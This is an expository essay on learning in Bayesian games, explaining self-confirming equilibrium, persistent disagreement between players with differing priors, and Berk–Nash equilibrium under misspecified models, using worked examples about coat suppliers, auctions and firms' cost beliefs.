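A fashion house makes either long or short coats each season. It privately learns which kind its customers want, and the two are equally likely. It earns 1 for making the right kind and 0 otherwise, so it always makes what customers want. Two suppliers must commit before they know its choice. Each can take a safe job worth 0.75. Supplier 1 can instead prepare for long coats, which pays 1 if the house makes them and 0 otherwise, and supplier 2 can prepare for short coats on the same terms. The game comes from *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, by Dekel and colleagues, but the fashion setting is added here.

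Supplier 1 thinks customers want long coats 90 percent of the time, and supplier 2 thinks 10 percent. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium with these priors, both suppliers know the house's strategy. Supplier 1 therefore prepares for long coats and supplier 2 for short ones. Each expects to earn 0.9 but earns only 0.5 on average. No common prior could lead both to take the risk, because long and short coats can't both have a probability of at least 75 percent.

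Now suppose the suppliers see which coats the house makes, season after season. Both learn that half the coats are long, so both switch to the safe job. But they never see what customers wanted, so they can disagree about that forever:

| | Supplier 1 believes | Supplier 2 believes |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers want long coats** | 90 percent of the time | 10 percent of the time |
| **When they do, the house makes long coats** | 5 times in 9 | Always |
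| **When they want short coats, the house makes long ones** | Never | 4 times in 9 |
| **Overall share of long coats** | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Each supplier thinks the house often misjudges its customers, and both suppliers' accounts fit the evidence perfectly. If the suppliers knew that the house always makes what customers want, they could infer demand from the coats it makes, and both would settle on 50 percent.

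### Self-confirming equilibrium

When both suppliers take the safe job and hold these beliefs, they are in a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about types and their conjecture about the others' strategies, and the beliefs and conjecture together correctly predict what the player sees.

Let μᵢ be player i's belief about types and σ̂₋ᵢ player i's conjecture about the others' strategies. Let p be the true distribution of types and σ₋ᵢ the others' actual strategies. For every type tᵢ, every action that type takes and every possible observation y, the equilibrium requires

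Σ μᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ̂₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the combinations of the others' types and actions that would lead player i to observe y.

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, players are right about each other's strategies, but their priors may be wrong by any amount. In a self-confirming equilibrium, they can be wrong about both, as long as their beliefs together correctly predict what they observe. Both suppliers preparing for coats is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with differing priors, but it isn't self-confirming if they see the coats. Both taking the safe job is self-confirming and is also the Bayes-Nash equilibrium with the correct prior.

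How much a self-confirming equilibrium rules out depends on what the players observe. The table gives the results of Dekel and colleagues, who assume that new types are drawn from the same distribution each round. Values are *private* if a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions but not on anyone else's type.

| What players see after each round | What a self-confirming equilibrium can be |
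|---|---|
| **Types and actions** | Only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with the correct prior |
| **Own payoffs, if every outcome pays a different amount** | The same |
| **Actions, if values are private** | The same strategies, but beliefs about types may be wrong |
| **Own payoffs, if some outcomes pay the same** | Sometimes not a Bayes-Nash equilibrium |
| **Nothing** | Any strategies that no other strategy dominates |

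Suppliers may not be able to learn the distribution from their payoffs alone. The safe job pays 0.75 whatever the house does, so a supplier who sees only their own profit learns nothing from taking it. If customers wanted long coats 90 percent of the time but supplier 1 put the figure at 50 percent, supplier 1 would take the safe job every season and never discover the mistake. With a high enough estimate, supplier 1 would instead prepare for long coats and find out that this was right.

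In a first-price auction, seeing past bids can be enough for bidders to learn equilibrium play, even if they disagree about the distribution of values. Battigalli and Siniscalchi doubted that bidders would learn to expect equilibrium play, because they don't see the values behind the bids. But a bidder who knows their own value needs to forecast only the rival's bid. Suppose past bids are uniform between 0 and 0.50. One bidder thinks values go up to 1 and rivals bid half of them, while another thinks values go up to 2 and rivals bid a quarter. Both make the same forecast, so both should bid half their own value. If play settles down, it is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with the correct prior, although this argument doesn't guarantee that it will settle. Their disagreement would matter if the seller switched to a second-price auction, because the first bidder would expect bids of up to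 1 and the second would expect bids of up to 2.

When values aren't private, players can know the correct prior, see every action and still choose badly. In another example from Dekel and colleagues, player 1's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise, and player 1 always chooses the action equal to their type. Player 2 also chooses +1 or −1, and earns the product of player 1's type and both actions, so +1 is always best. But player 2 sees only that player 1 chooses +1 two thirds of the time. This would also happen if type −1 always chose +1 and type +1 chose between the two actions by tossing a coin. If player 2 believes player 1 behaves this way, they expect to lose 1/3 by choosing +1, so they choose −1.

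### Why lasting differences are hard to justify

As Dekel and colleagues argue, experience is unlikely to lead players to a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with differing priors, because finding out which types take which actions usually also reveals how common each type is. Players who see too little to learn how common the types are will often see too little to learn each other's strategies. The equilibrium with differing priors may then be self-confirming, but so are many other outcomes. If the suppliers see nothing, every combination of their choices is self-confirming, including both preparing for coats.

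In some games, repeated play does not teach players the distribution of types. Suppose two partners each decide whether to expand. If both expand, each earns 1 in a strong market and loses 1 in a weak one. If neither expands, these payoffs are reversed. If only one expands, both earn 0 in either market. When one partner is certain the market is strong and the other is certain it is weak, the first always expands and the second never does. Both earn 0 every time, so they learn nothing about the market and their disagreement can last.

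Dekel and colleagues accept that some situations are better modelled without a common prior. They object only to using Bayes-Nash equilibrium there without explaining how the players reached it. They consider it a weak defence to say that players got there by reasoning instead of experience, since a game can have several equilibria and finding one can take a lot of information and computation. The earlier duopoly with openly differing priors is therefore hard to defend in an old market where firms can see each other's past costs. In a new market, the firms haven't had time to learn the odds or each other's strategies, so their priors could differ, but the use of equilibrium would still need explaining.

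### Convergence when everyone sees every type

*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026) studies learning under very favourable conditions. The same players meet in every round, and after each round they all see everyone's type. The players start with different priors over the possible type distributions, and may be averse to the risk from both their rivals' types and their own ignorance of the distribution. In each round they play an equilibrium based on their current beliefs, without considering later rounds.

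Tao and Xu prove that, under suitable conditions, the players' strategies converge to the equilibrium they would play if they knew the true distribution. They also give a rate of convergence that applies after a finite number of rounds, which is more useful in practice than a result about infinitely many rounds. The players must know a family of distributions that includes the true one, so they only need to learn its parameters.

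The model also assumes that the players' beliefs and attitudes to risk are common knowledge in every round. Tao and Xu make this assumption to avoid "an additional hierarchy of beliefs", but real players may not know how quickly their rivals learn. A firm that starts at 90 percent and gives that belief the weight of 10,000 observations is still at 86 percent after seeing 1,000 costs, half of them low. A rival that has seen the same costs can't tell whether it faces this firm or one that has already moved to 50 percent.

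A player's own type can also be evidence about the distribution. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that 90 percent or 10 percent of firms have low costs. If the firm has a low cost but doesn't use that as evidence, it gives a 50 percent probability that a rival has a low cost too. If it does, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Tao and Xu analyse both methods and show that the resulting strategies become the same as data accumulate. In early rounds, the analyst should use 82 percent, since an interim belief takes the player's own type into account.

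### When the same evidence has two meanings

The players in Tao and Xu's model know exactly how the data relate to what they want to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues show that people can fail to agree if they are even slightly unsure of this relationship.

Suppose two firms follow a series of public reports, each good or bad, to learn whether low costs are common or rare in their industry. Firm 1 starts with a probability of 1/3 that they are common, and firm 2 starts with 2/3. Firm 1 is 99 percent sure that the reports are right 70 percent of the time, give or take half a percentage point. Firm 2 is equally sure that the figure is 72 percent. Each firm sees a 1 percent chance that the reports are useless, meaning that any long-run share of good reports is equally likely whether low costs are common or rare.

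If the share of good reports settles at 70 percent, firm 1 becomes almost certain that low costs are common. Firm 2 expected 72 or 28 percent, so it eventually decides that the reports are useless and returns to its initial probability of 2/3. If the share settles at 72 percent, firm 2 becomes almost certain that low costs are common, and firm 1 returns to its initial 1/3. For any share, their final probabilities differ by about a third or more. Each firm starts out almost certain that it will learn the truth and that the other won't. They still end up agreeing about how many future reports will be good, just as the suppliers agreed about the coats.

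Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which people are sure to agree has versions arbitrarily close to it in which they are almost sure to disagree. In one standard case, agreement survives small doubts if the probability of surprising results falls quickly, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Disagreement can also take a very long time to appear. After 500 reports, 70 percent of them good, both firms would be almost certain that low costs are common, because it takes many thousands of reports to tell 70 percent from 72. For players with a few dozen rounds of experience, this problem matters much less than their inability to see types.

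### Players with the wrong model

Some players rule out the truth from the start, perhaps because they use a simplified model. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) points out that a purely Bayesian player who does this can never come to believe the truth. *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for such players. Each plays a best response to their own belief, which must fit the data as well as any belief they consider possible. Nash and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases.

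The fit of a model θ depends on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

Σ q(y) log [q(y) / q_θ(y)]

where q(y) is the true probability of observation y and q_θ(y) is the model's. A smaller divergence means a better fit. If half of all firms have low costs, but firm 1 considers only shares of 60 percent or more and firm 2 only shares of 40 percent or less, they end up certain of 60 and 40 percent. Beliefs may also never settle. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe someone who tosses a fair coin but thinks the probability of heads must be 25 or 75 percent. Each head triples the odds on 75 percent and each tail divides them by three, so this person swings between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other forever.

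A player's own actions can make a wrong model harder to correct. In another of their examples, a buyer offers a price, and the seller accepts if the object is worth no more than that to the seller. The buyer overlooks that a higher price attracts better objects. Suppose the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the object is worth 0.3 more to the buyer. The buyer first expects an average value of 0.8 and offers 0.40. The objects bought at that price are worth only 0.50 on average, so the buyer lowers the offer to 0.25, then to about 0.21, and eventually settles at 0.20. An offer of 0.30 would be best and would earn 12.5 percent more, but the buyer stays at 0.20 because the results there match the buyer's expectations.

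In a master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) considers players who suspect that their models are wrong and so choose cautiously. Such players may abandon a mixed Nash equilibrium even if their conjectures are correct. In the mixed equilibrium of the joint project, for example, low-cost firms are indifferent between investing and staying out, so a little caution about the rival's behaviour keeps them out. Formenti proves that an equilibrium for cautious players exists under certain conditions, and that more informative feedback leaves fewer possible outcomes. Greater caution doesn't always have such a predictable effect.

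### Before treating an estimated prior as known

An analyst with good records may estimate the distribution of types accurately, but the players know it only if they had similar information. A regulator's file of past costs is poor evidence of what firms believe if the firms never saw the file. The analyst should list what each player saw after each round and check whether the player could have learned the distribution from this information alone.

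It also matters whether types change between rounds. If a rival's cost stays the same for years, firms that see its output can learn to predict that output without knowing how costs are distributed. Dekel and colleagues show that with fixed types, private values and visible actions, a self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual costs, so the distribution that produced those costs no longer matters.

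Estimating types from actions can be circular. Bids between 0 and 0.50 imply values of up to 1 only if bidders bid half their values. An analyst who assumes this to estimate the prior can't use the estimate as evidence that bidders play the equilibrium. If values are private, it is safer to calculate how much each player could have gained by responding better to the rivals' past actions. This doesn't require a prior, and a small gain is evidence that play has settled down.

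Finally, the analyst should consider how much experience the players have. After 20 observations, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two players who saw different samples could easily be 16 points apart. The analyst can solve the game with beliefs that far apart, first as if the players knew each other's estimates and then as if they didn't. If the predicted actions hardly change, treating the estimated prior as common knowledge does little harm.
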